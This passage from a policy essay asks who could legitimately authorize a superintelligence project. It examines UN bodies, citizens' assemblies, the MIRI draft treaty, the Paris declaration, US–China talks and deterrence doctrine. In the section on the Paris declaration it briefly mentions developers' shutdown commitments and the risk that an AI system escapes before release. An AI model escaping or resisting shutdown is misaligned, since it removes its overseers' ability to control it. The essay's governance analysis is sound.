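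Campaigners have long wanted a more formal body, a parliamentary assembly at the United Nations. The General Assembly could probably create one as an advisory body without amending the UN Charter. National parliaments would send members at first, and direct elections might come later. The assembly would include opposition politicians, whom a government's ambassador doesn't represent, so it could reflect divisions within a country. The European Parliament began in much the same way in the 1950s, with delegates from national parliaments and very little power. It first held direct elections in 1979 and gained a substantial role in making laws only in the 1990s. A UN assembly could take as long to gain a similar role, and developers are unlikely to wait for it.

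A citizens' assembly can meet much sooner, because its members are chosen by lottery instead of elected. In 2021 organizers chose 100 people from around the world to deliberate about climate change before that year's UN conference. If such a group mirrored the world's population, about four of its members would be American. Lacey suggests a European version with 200 members serving for a year. It could send a parliament a notice of concern when it thought the parliament was ignoring people in other countries, and the parliament would have to reply with reasons. If the assembly found the reply unsatisfactory, it could publish a censure.

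Congress could ignore such a notice about superintelligence, but it would at least have to explain why 79 million expected deaths abroad were acceptable. An assembly could also show what people in Lagos and Lima think after hearing the evidence, something no government currently knows. With 100 members chosen at random, its result could easily differ by ten percentage points from what the whole world would decide after the same discussions, though 1,000 members would reduce that margin to about three points.

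A random sample cannot give consent for everyone else. If 70 of the 100 members accepted a 1% risk of death, that would be good evidence that many others would accept it too, but the shopkeeper would not have chosen any of the 70 and couldn't vote them out. Lacey expects only marginal gains from such devices. He thinks the best protection for outsiders is international institutions in which states are equal and decisions need unanimity or a large majority.

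### Legislators who campaign across borders

Some legislators are already trying to coordinate on superintelligence, mostly through ControlAI, an organization that helped draft the British bill and also runs a campaign in Canada. The campaign's supporters come from several parties and include the former ministers Jonathan Wilkinson and Steven Guilbeault, according to ControlAI's *Campaign Statement*. They want Canada to negotiate a "trust but verify" system to prohibit the development of superintelligence.

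The campaign is small but has grown quickly. Its Canadian lead reports that he has briefed more than 135 members of the country's parliament since July 2025, and that over 40 members, a little under a tenth of the total, now support the statement (Ishual (2026), *You (yes You) might secretly be really good at xrisk advocacy!*). In Britain, *How effective is ControlAI's parliamentary outreach?* counted 125 supporters by May 2026, 93 at Westminster and 32 in the devolved legislatures. By March the group had briefed 279 lawmakers and more than 90 congressional offices in the United States, and it planned to work in every G7 country, according to *ControlAI's 2025 Impact Report* (Andrea (2026)).

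These are mostly the campaign's own figures, and hearing a briefing or signing a statement is much easier than voting against one's government. The British government has declined to back the bill despite its supporters. The figures are better evidence that legislators in several countries will take the danger seriously when somebody explains it. They also show how judgments become correlated, since the same group is briefing lawmakers in London, Ottawa, Berlin and Washington. If the group is wrong about superintelligence, many of those lawmakers will be wrong too. AI companies, which have far more lobbyists, can spread their own mistakes in the same way.

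On 12 November 2026 the European Parliament voted by 405 to 133, with 60 abstentions, for a non-binding resolution that calls for an international agreement on technologies with global security implications, modelled on nuclear non-proliferation, according to The Brussels Times' *MEPs push for stricter AI oversight in European democracy and governance* (2026). Most of the resolution is about AI in elections and public administration. *European Parliament Divided on How to Govern AI At Home and Abroad* (Soares, 2026) describes a debate three weeks earlier, in which members broadly agreed on the need to work with the United States and China but disagreed about how strictly to regulate AI at home. The Irish member Michael McNamara said they had to start talking to people they don't agree with, "and that means talking to China".

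No comparable campaign can operate in China, where a legislator who publicly opposed a national AI project would take a considerable personal risk. For now the effort is concentrated in the G7. If it succeeded there, seven countries that are home to many of the leading developers would ban superintelligence, and people elsewhere would be safer without having been asked. But the G7 countries have less than 10% of the world's population, so if all seven legislatures later voted to lift the ban, more than 90% of the people at risk would have had no representative in any of the votes.

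## Could an international body give the authorization?

A treaty can let a permanent body make a decision without sending it back to every legislature. Countries accept the body's voting rule when they join and are then bound even by votes they lose. A country that agreed to such a procedure has a weaker complaint about the result than one that nobody consulted. How much weaker depends on how the body works and how freely the country joined.

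### When does a global body have the right to rule?

*The Legitimacy of Global Governance Institutions* (Buchanan and Keohane, 2006) proposes a test for bodies such as the World Trade Organization. By its definition, a body is legitimate if its officials are justified in making rules and trying to get others to follow them, and if those others have a moral reason to comply, or at least not to interfere, even when they dislike a particular rule. Unlike a vote in Congress, a licence from such a body for a superintelligence project in Nevada would give Nigeria a moral reason not to obstruct the project, even if Nigerian experts thought the licence was a mistake.

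Buchanan and Keohane argue that a treaty between states is not enough to make an international body legitimate, because many governments abuse their own people and do not represent them. They also think it is unrealistic to hold such a body to the democratic standards that people apply to states. Nor do they require it to be perfectly just, because people disagree about what justice requires and progress toward it depends on having institutions that work.

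Their own standard requires that democratic states consent to the body and continue to do so. The body must not persistently violate basic human rights. It must provide benefits that people could not get from a feasible alternative, and its conduct must roughly match its stated goals and procedures. It must also be accountable, which means giving outsiders enough reliable information to judge its work and letting them challenge the terms on which it answers to them.

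An AI authority could pass the comparative test quite easily, because even a clumsy international body might be better for most of humanity than Congress deciding alone. The theory's other parts are harder to apply to a danger of extinction. Ongoing consent protects a country from a bad trade body because the country can eventually withdraw, but no country can withdraw after a decision that kills everyone. Accountability has the same limit, since its purpose in this theory is to help an institution revise its goals when critics find mistakes.

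If exposing people to a 1% chance of death without their agreement violates their basic right to life, the body would lose its legitimacy by issuing the licence. Buchanan and Keohane were writing about institutions that regulate trade, lending and pollution, and they deliberately set a minimum standard. An AI authority that met this standard would probably have the right to set safety rules, but it might need more than that to accept a risk of death on behalf of 8.23 billion people.

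### Advising, inspecting, forbidding and authorizing

Most international bodies that deal with dangerous technology have no power to authorize it. Some only advise, such as the UN-backed scientific panel on AI. The panel warned in September 2026 that current safeguards were "unravelling", according to *World leaders at the UN call to rein in superintelligence race* (Aguirre, 2026), but no company has to act on the panel's advice.

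International Atomic Energy Agency (IAEA) inspectors check that countries are not diverting nuclear material from civilian use to weapons, but each government licenses its own reactors. The UN Security Council can require countries to ban an activity. In 2004 it ordered every UN member to pass laws against helping private groups obtain nuclear, chemical or biological weapons, and the order took effect without any country ratifying it.

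A few international bodies already grant authorizations. The International Seabed Authority, for example, issues contracts for exploring the deep seabed. A closer precedent for a global risk is smallpox, which killed some 300 million people in the twentieth century. Since its eradication, only two laboratories, one in Atlanta and one in Siberia, have officially kept the live virus. The World Health Assembly, where each member of the World Health Organization (WHO) has one vote, planned to have them destroy it in 1999. That year it let them keep the virus temporarily for research, and it has postponed the destruction ever since. A WHO committee reviews the experiments that the laboratories propose.

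American government scientists already ask an international body, the WHO, before they work with live smallpox virus, which could cause a pandemic. But this arrangement depends on cooperation. The United States and Russia hold the stocks, both have argued for keeping them, and the WHO cannot take them by force. It also helps that very few people want to work with the live virus and nobody expects to make a fortune from it.

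### A treaty to halt superintelligence

The most detailed proposal for AI is a draft treaty published in November 2025 by researchers at the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), a nonprofit that works on the dangers of superintelligence. *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence* proposes a halt that might last for decades, but acknowledges that governments are not yet willing to agree to one.

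The draft limits the number of arithmetic operations that a developer may use to train an AI system. It bans training runs above 10²⁴ operations and requires approval for runs between 10²² and 10²⁴. Smaller runs need no approval. The cap is low, since training the Chinese model DeepSeek-R1 took about four times as many operations as the cap allows.

A cap of this kind weakens as training methods improve. The researchers cite an estimate that the computing needed to reach a given level of ability falls by a factor of three each year. At that rate, a training run at the cap after five years could match one that uses 243 (3⁵) times as much computing today. The draft therefore also restricts research that would make AI more capable or its training more efficient.

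Anyone with more computing power than 16 H100s, a type of advanced AI chip, would have to keep the equipment in a monitored facility. Sixteen of these chips cost about $500,000 in 2025. Running continuously at full speed, they would need roughly two years to reach the cap, so cheating with a small unmonitored cluster would be slow.

The treaty would be open to all countries, with the United States and China leading. Countries that stayed out would lose access to advanced AI chips and the equipment for making them. The researchers expect that loss, the two powers' influence, and possible sanctions to bring in nearly every country.

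An Executive Council would set policy, and at first its only members would be the United States and China. Both would have to agree to every active decision. The Council would appoint the head of a technical agency, and either government could veto the agency's decisions. The Council could invite other countries to join its discussions, but they would have no vote.

This arrangement would itself be a system of authorization. Before a run between the two thresholds could start, American and Chinese inspectors at the site would both have to approve it in writing. A university in Lagos would need permission from the United States and China to train a medium-sized model, but Nigeria would have no equivalent power over an American run.

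To check compliance, governments would trace chips through sales records, electricity use and their own intelligence. Inspectors would examine training code and data, and interview researchers. Whistleblowers would receive legal protection and offers of asylum. If evidence pointed to a secret site, the host country would have to admit inspectors within 24 hours, up to 20 times a year.

But such an inspection would need the consensus of the Executive Council, so China and the United States could each block inspections on their own territory. Under the Chemical Weapons Convention, by contrast, a surprise inspection goes ahead unless three-quarters of the executive council vote to stop it. To compensate for these vetoes, the MIRI draft would let the two governments run independent verification programmes, with full access to the technical agency's information. That may reassure Washington and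 Beijing, but other members would have to rely on whatever the two chose to share.

### Two votes to lift the halt

Article XIV of the draft lets the Executive Council amend the treaty. It must send the proposed change to all members with an explanation, and members can suggest amendments of their own. But a change takes effect as soon as the Council reaches consensus. The United States and China could therefore end the halt, or permit one project, over the objections of every other country.

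The two countries have about 21% of the world's population. If they licensed a project with a 1% chance of killing everyone, around 65 million of the 82 million expected deaths would be in countries without a vote. The draft also doesn't require Congress to approve the change. American presidents normally send treaty amendments to the Senate, but senators who wanted to be sure of a vote on lifting the halt would have to insist on one before approving the treaty.

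The researchers would keep the Council small because AI changes quickly and two governments can respond faster than 150. They also point out that either government could block a weakening of the rules. This protects other countries as long as the two disagree, which they often do, but not if both decide that superintelligence is now safe enough or that they want to own it jointly.

The other members arguably consented in advance, since they read Article XIV before joining, but their consent would count for more if they had been free to stay out. Under the draft, a country that refused to join would lose its supply of AI chips. A country that later withdrew would have to give 12 months' notice and surrender or disable its large chip clusters and chip-making equipment. Buchanan and Keohane doubt that a weak state's consent counts for much when it has no real alternative.

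The MIRI researchers suggest conditions for ending the halt, including a years-long record of success in solving problems with AI control, established agreement that the methods work on superintelligence, and a globally monitored project to build it. But Article XIV requires none of these, and the researchers leave the details open.

Much of this would be easy to change. The draft could let the Council tighten the rules by itself, which may have to happen within days, but require a broad majority of members to loosen them, since lifting a halt is seldom urgent. The strongest counterexample is a secret project close to success, which might tempt other governments to abandon the halt and try to finish first. But rushing to build a second dangerous system could add to the risk, and the treaty already provides ways to stop the first.

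### The Call for Control

In September 2026 Norway and Finland led a much less ambitious appeal. *A Call for Control of Frontier AI Models* (President of the Republic of Finland, 2026) asks companies for independent testing before deployment and asks governments for common standards. It also asks UN members to "explore creating an international institution" that could set standards, enable verification and convene states when AI systems cross capability thresholds.

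Twenty countries and the European Commission signed the statement, not 22 countries as Aguirre says. It has 22 signatures because Finland's president and prime minister both signed. The countries are Australia, Bahrain, Canada, Denmark, Estonia, Finland, Germany, Iceland, Ireland, Kazakhstan, Kenya, Latvia, Moldova, the Netherlands, Norway, Singapore, South Africa, Spain, Türkiye and the United Arab Emirates. Together they have about 500 million people, or 6% of humanity.

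None of the Security Council's five permanent members (the United States, China, Russia, Britain and France) signed the statement, and neither did India, Japan or Nigeria. More leaders can still sign, and a group this varied is a reasonable start. But the countries with the most advanced AI projects mostly have not signed.

The proposed institution would inspect and advise. The Call gives it no power to forbid or permit a project, and doesn't specify what the states would do at their meeting. If the states meet only after a system has crossed a threshold, the dangerous system may already exist. A body meant to authorize superintelligence would have to meet before training began and rely on predictions of what the system could do. The MIRI researchers chose limits on computing because nobody can make those predictions with confidence.

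### Nine governments and nine companies in Paris

On 9 November 2026 President Emmanuel Macron hosted a meeting that produced a joint declaration by governments and AI companies. The first published list, in the Prime Minister of Canada's *Joint declaration on Paris call for AI safety and security* (2026), had six governments: Bahrain, Canada, Finland, France, the Netherlands and Norway. A day later, Government.nl's *Paris Declaration on AI safety and security* (2026) added Japan, Sierra Leone and the United Kingdom. It also listed nine companies, including OpenAI, Anthropic and Microsoft, but omitted Sakana AI, a Japanese company on the first list.

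The signatories promised a common framework for evaluating the most advanced models and agreed to publish non-sensitive findings. The developers promised to build ways to shut down models within their control, even during training and internal use. Being able to shut down a model at those stages matters for superintelligence because a system could escape before any public release. The governments also recognized that the law should clarify who is responsible for large-scale damage, including damage across borders.

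The declaration leaves the decisions with national authorities. Companies must comply with standards that the "competent national authorities" set or recognize, so an American company would still seek permission from the US government. The signatories also agreed to explore whether an international mechanism for sharing information on serious incidents would help.

Stanciuc (2026) notes in *AI firms sign Macron's Paris Call* that the declaration sets no shared limits on risk, and reports that CeSIA, a French AI safety group, objected that it has no means of enforcement. The US treasury secretary, Scott Bessent, took part in the discussions, but the United States did not sign. Neither did China, Google or Meta. Public promises from some leading developers are useful, but the companies that would create the risk cannot consent to it for the people abroad who would bear it.

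### Who could cast the deciding votes?

Neither the Call nor the Paris declaration creates a body that could license a superintelligence, so governments would have to create one or give the job to an existing institution. The table compares four possibilities, assuming that a treaty had first banned the technology and that every UN member had joined it.

| Who would decide | Votes needed to permit a project | Whom it leaves out |
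|---|---|---|
| UN Security Council | Nine of 15, with no veto from the five permanent members | The 178 countries without a seat |
| UN General Assembly | Two-thirds of the countries voting | No member country, but people in large countries count for very little |
| Agency board like the IAEA's | Usually a majority of 35 | The 158 countries without a seat |
| US–China council | Both governments | 191 countries with 79% of humanity |

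The Security Council has the strongest legal powers, because UN members must carry out its decisions. It could ban superintelligence everywhere with one resolution, though the United States could veto it. If a ban passed with no expiry date, lifting it would take another resolution, which any permanent member could veto. This might suit people who want authorization to be difficult, but the five governments with that power govern only about a quarter of the world's people, and they owe their seats to the outcome of World War II.

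The great advantage of the UN General Assembly is that every member country has a vote. But its decisions on AI would be binding only if a treaty made them so. Countries with only about 8% of the world's people could also form a two-thirds majority, and Taiwan, whose factories make most of the advanced AI chips, has no seat.

An agency board could develop more expertise than either. The IAEA's outgoing board picks 13 of the next board's 35 members, mainly from the countries most advanced in nuclear technology, and the full membership elects the other 22 to balance the regions. An AI agency that copied this rule would reserve seats for countries whose companies wanted its permission. Those countries would know the most about the technology but would also have the most to gain from a licence.

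A council of two would be the quickest to set up and would include the governments best able to stop a project. In all four cases, though, governments would cast the votes, including some that nobody elected.

### What Washington and Beijing have agreed

The United States and China held official talks on AI in Geneva in May 2024, and that November President Joe Biden and President Xi Jinping agreed that humans should control decisions to use nuclear weapons. *The U.S. and China are quietly talking AI guardrails* (Roytburg, 2026) reports that the two countries had just held another AI dialogue when Xi visited Washington in September 2026. At the White House, Xi urged safeguards to keep AI under human control, while President Trump resisted restrictions (The Business Times, *'Under human control'*, 2026). Neither government has announced anything about who may authorize a superintelligence.

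The two governments then announced a continuing dialogue on risks and benefits and a channel for communicating about incidents. The American text called the talks a "Super Intelligence (SI) Dialogue", and the Chinese text called them an "AI Dialogue". *U.S. And China Vow Greater Cooperation On AI* (2026) explains that "super intelligence" is Trump's preferred name for AI in general. The American name is therefore poor evidence that the governments had agreed to negotiate about AI that surpasses humans at nearly everything.

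Trump and Xi met again in Shenzhen on 19 November and agreed to establish "minimum guardrails" for AI. Trump told reporters that they had discussed superintelligence but had not gone into a definition (BigGo Finance, 2026, *US, China Leaders Agree on "Minimum Guardrails" for AI at Third Summit*). The United States had tightened restrictions on selling advanced AI chips to China just before the meeting. The leaders also agreed that humans should stay involved in major military decisions made with AI, but neither side has explained how this would work (Udinmwen, 2026, *Trump and Xi agreed to keep humans in charge of military AI*).

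A channel for incidents is worth having. If an AI system attacked Chinese computers from an American data centre, a quick call might convince Beijing that Washington had not ordered it. The MIRI researchers include such secure channels in the second of six stages toward a safe superintelligence. The third stage is negotiation over a ban on large training runs and how to verify it. The announcements contain no limit on training, no inspections, no promise to ask the other government before starting a project, and no role for the rest of the world in the talks.

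### Do people want international control?

Surveys suggest that many people support international regulation of AI, though the result depends heavily on the question. The University of Melbourne and the consulting firm KPMG surveyed more than 48,000 people in 47 countries in late 2024 and early 2025. They found that 76% supported international laws to regulate AI, while 69% supported regulation by their own government. Respondents could support both.

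A 2017 poll for the Global Challenges Foundation came closer to the question of authority. It covered about 8,000 adults in eight countries, including the United States, China and India. Some 71% agreed that there should be a new supranational organization to make "enforceable global decisions" on global risks. But the question was about global risks in general, and people may like such an organization less once it overrules their own government.

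In 2025, the Pew Research Center asked about 28,000 adults in 25 countries whom they trusted to regulate AI effectively. In the median country, 55% trusted their own government and 53% trusted the European Union, but only 37% trusted the United States and 27% trusted China. This is a problem for a treaty that would give votes only to the United States and China.

None of these surveys asked whether an international body should be able to permit a project that might kill everyone. Someone who wants international rules for AI may want them in order to prevent such a project. The results are good evidence that the public would accept an international body that sets standards, and perhaps one that forbids things. We can infer very little from them about whether people would accept such a body's decision to permit a superintelligence.

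### If one country goes ahead alone

If Congress licensed a project and most other governments objected, they could protest, impose sanctions or withhold chips. The MIRI draft would also let members, as a last resort, use sabotage or military force against a project anywhere, including in countries that never joined. The draft bases this on the right of self-defence in the UN Charter. But the Charter refers to cases where "an armed attack occurs", and counting a company's training of an AI system as an armed attack would stretch that wording considerably.

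Dan Hendrycks, Eric Schmidt and Alexandr Wang argue in *Superintelligence Strategy* (2025) that the great powers already deter one another in roughly this way. Any state that tried to build a superintelligence would expect its rivals to disable the project before it succeeded, so each state should hesitate to start. They call this Mutual Assured AI Malfunction, after the nuclear doctrine of mutual assured destruction. They want governments to make it more stable by stating clearly what would provoke a response and keeping data centres away from cities.

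If they are right, a country that went ahead alone would need its strongest rivals to at least tolerate the project. That would give a kind of veto to states capable of carrying out the threat, such as China, but not to states that are not, such as Nigeria. The threat would also not depend on whether the project was legitimate. One country could still sabotage a project that 150 others had approved.

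Critics doubt that the deterrent would work. A government can tell when a nuclear missile has hit it, but it may not know when a rival's AI has become dangerous, and the political scientist Jason Ross Arnold argues that this makes both missed warnings and false alarms likely. Researchers at RAND, an American policy institute, have questioned the comparison with nuclear weapons because nuclear deterrence threatens retaliation after an attack, whereas this policy would require a state to strike first, against a project that its rival might hide, disperse or rebuild. Hendrycks and his colleague Adam Khoja reply that deterrence can work without perfect information, because a state that is unsure how far it can go before a rival attacks may stop well short of that point.

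An attack would also put other people at risk. Suppose sabotaging a data centre in Nevada had a 5% chance of starting a nuclear war that killed two billion people. That is 100 million expected deaths, more than the 82 million from a project with a 1% chance of killing everyone. If the chance of war were 1%, the expected deaths would fall to 20 million, and the attack might look justified if it ended the project for good. If it only delayed the project by a year, most of the original danger would remain. In either case, the attacking government would choose which risks the shopkeeper in Lagos must face, and she would have no more say in that choice than in Congress's decision.
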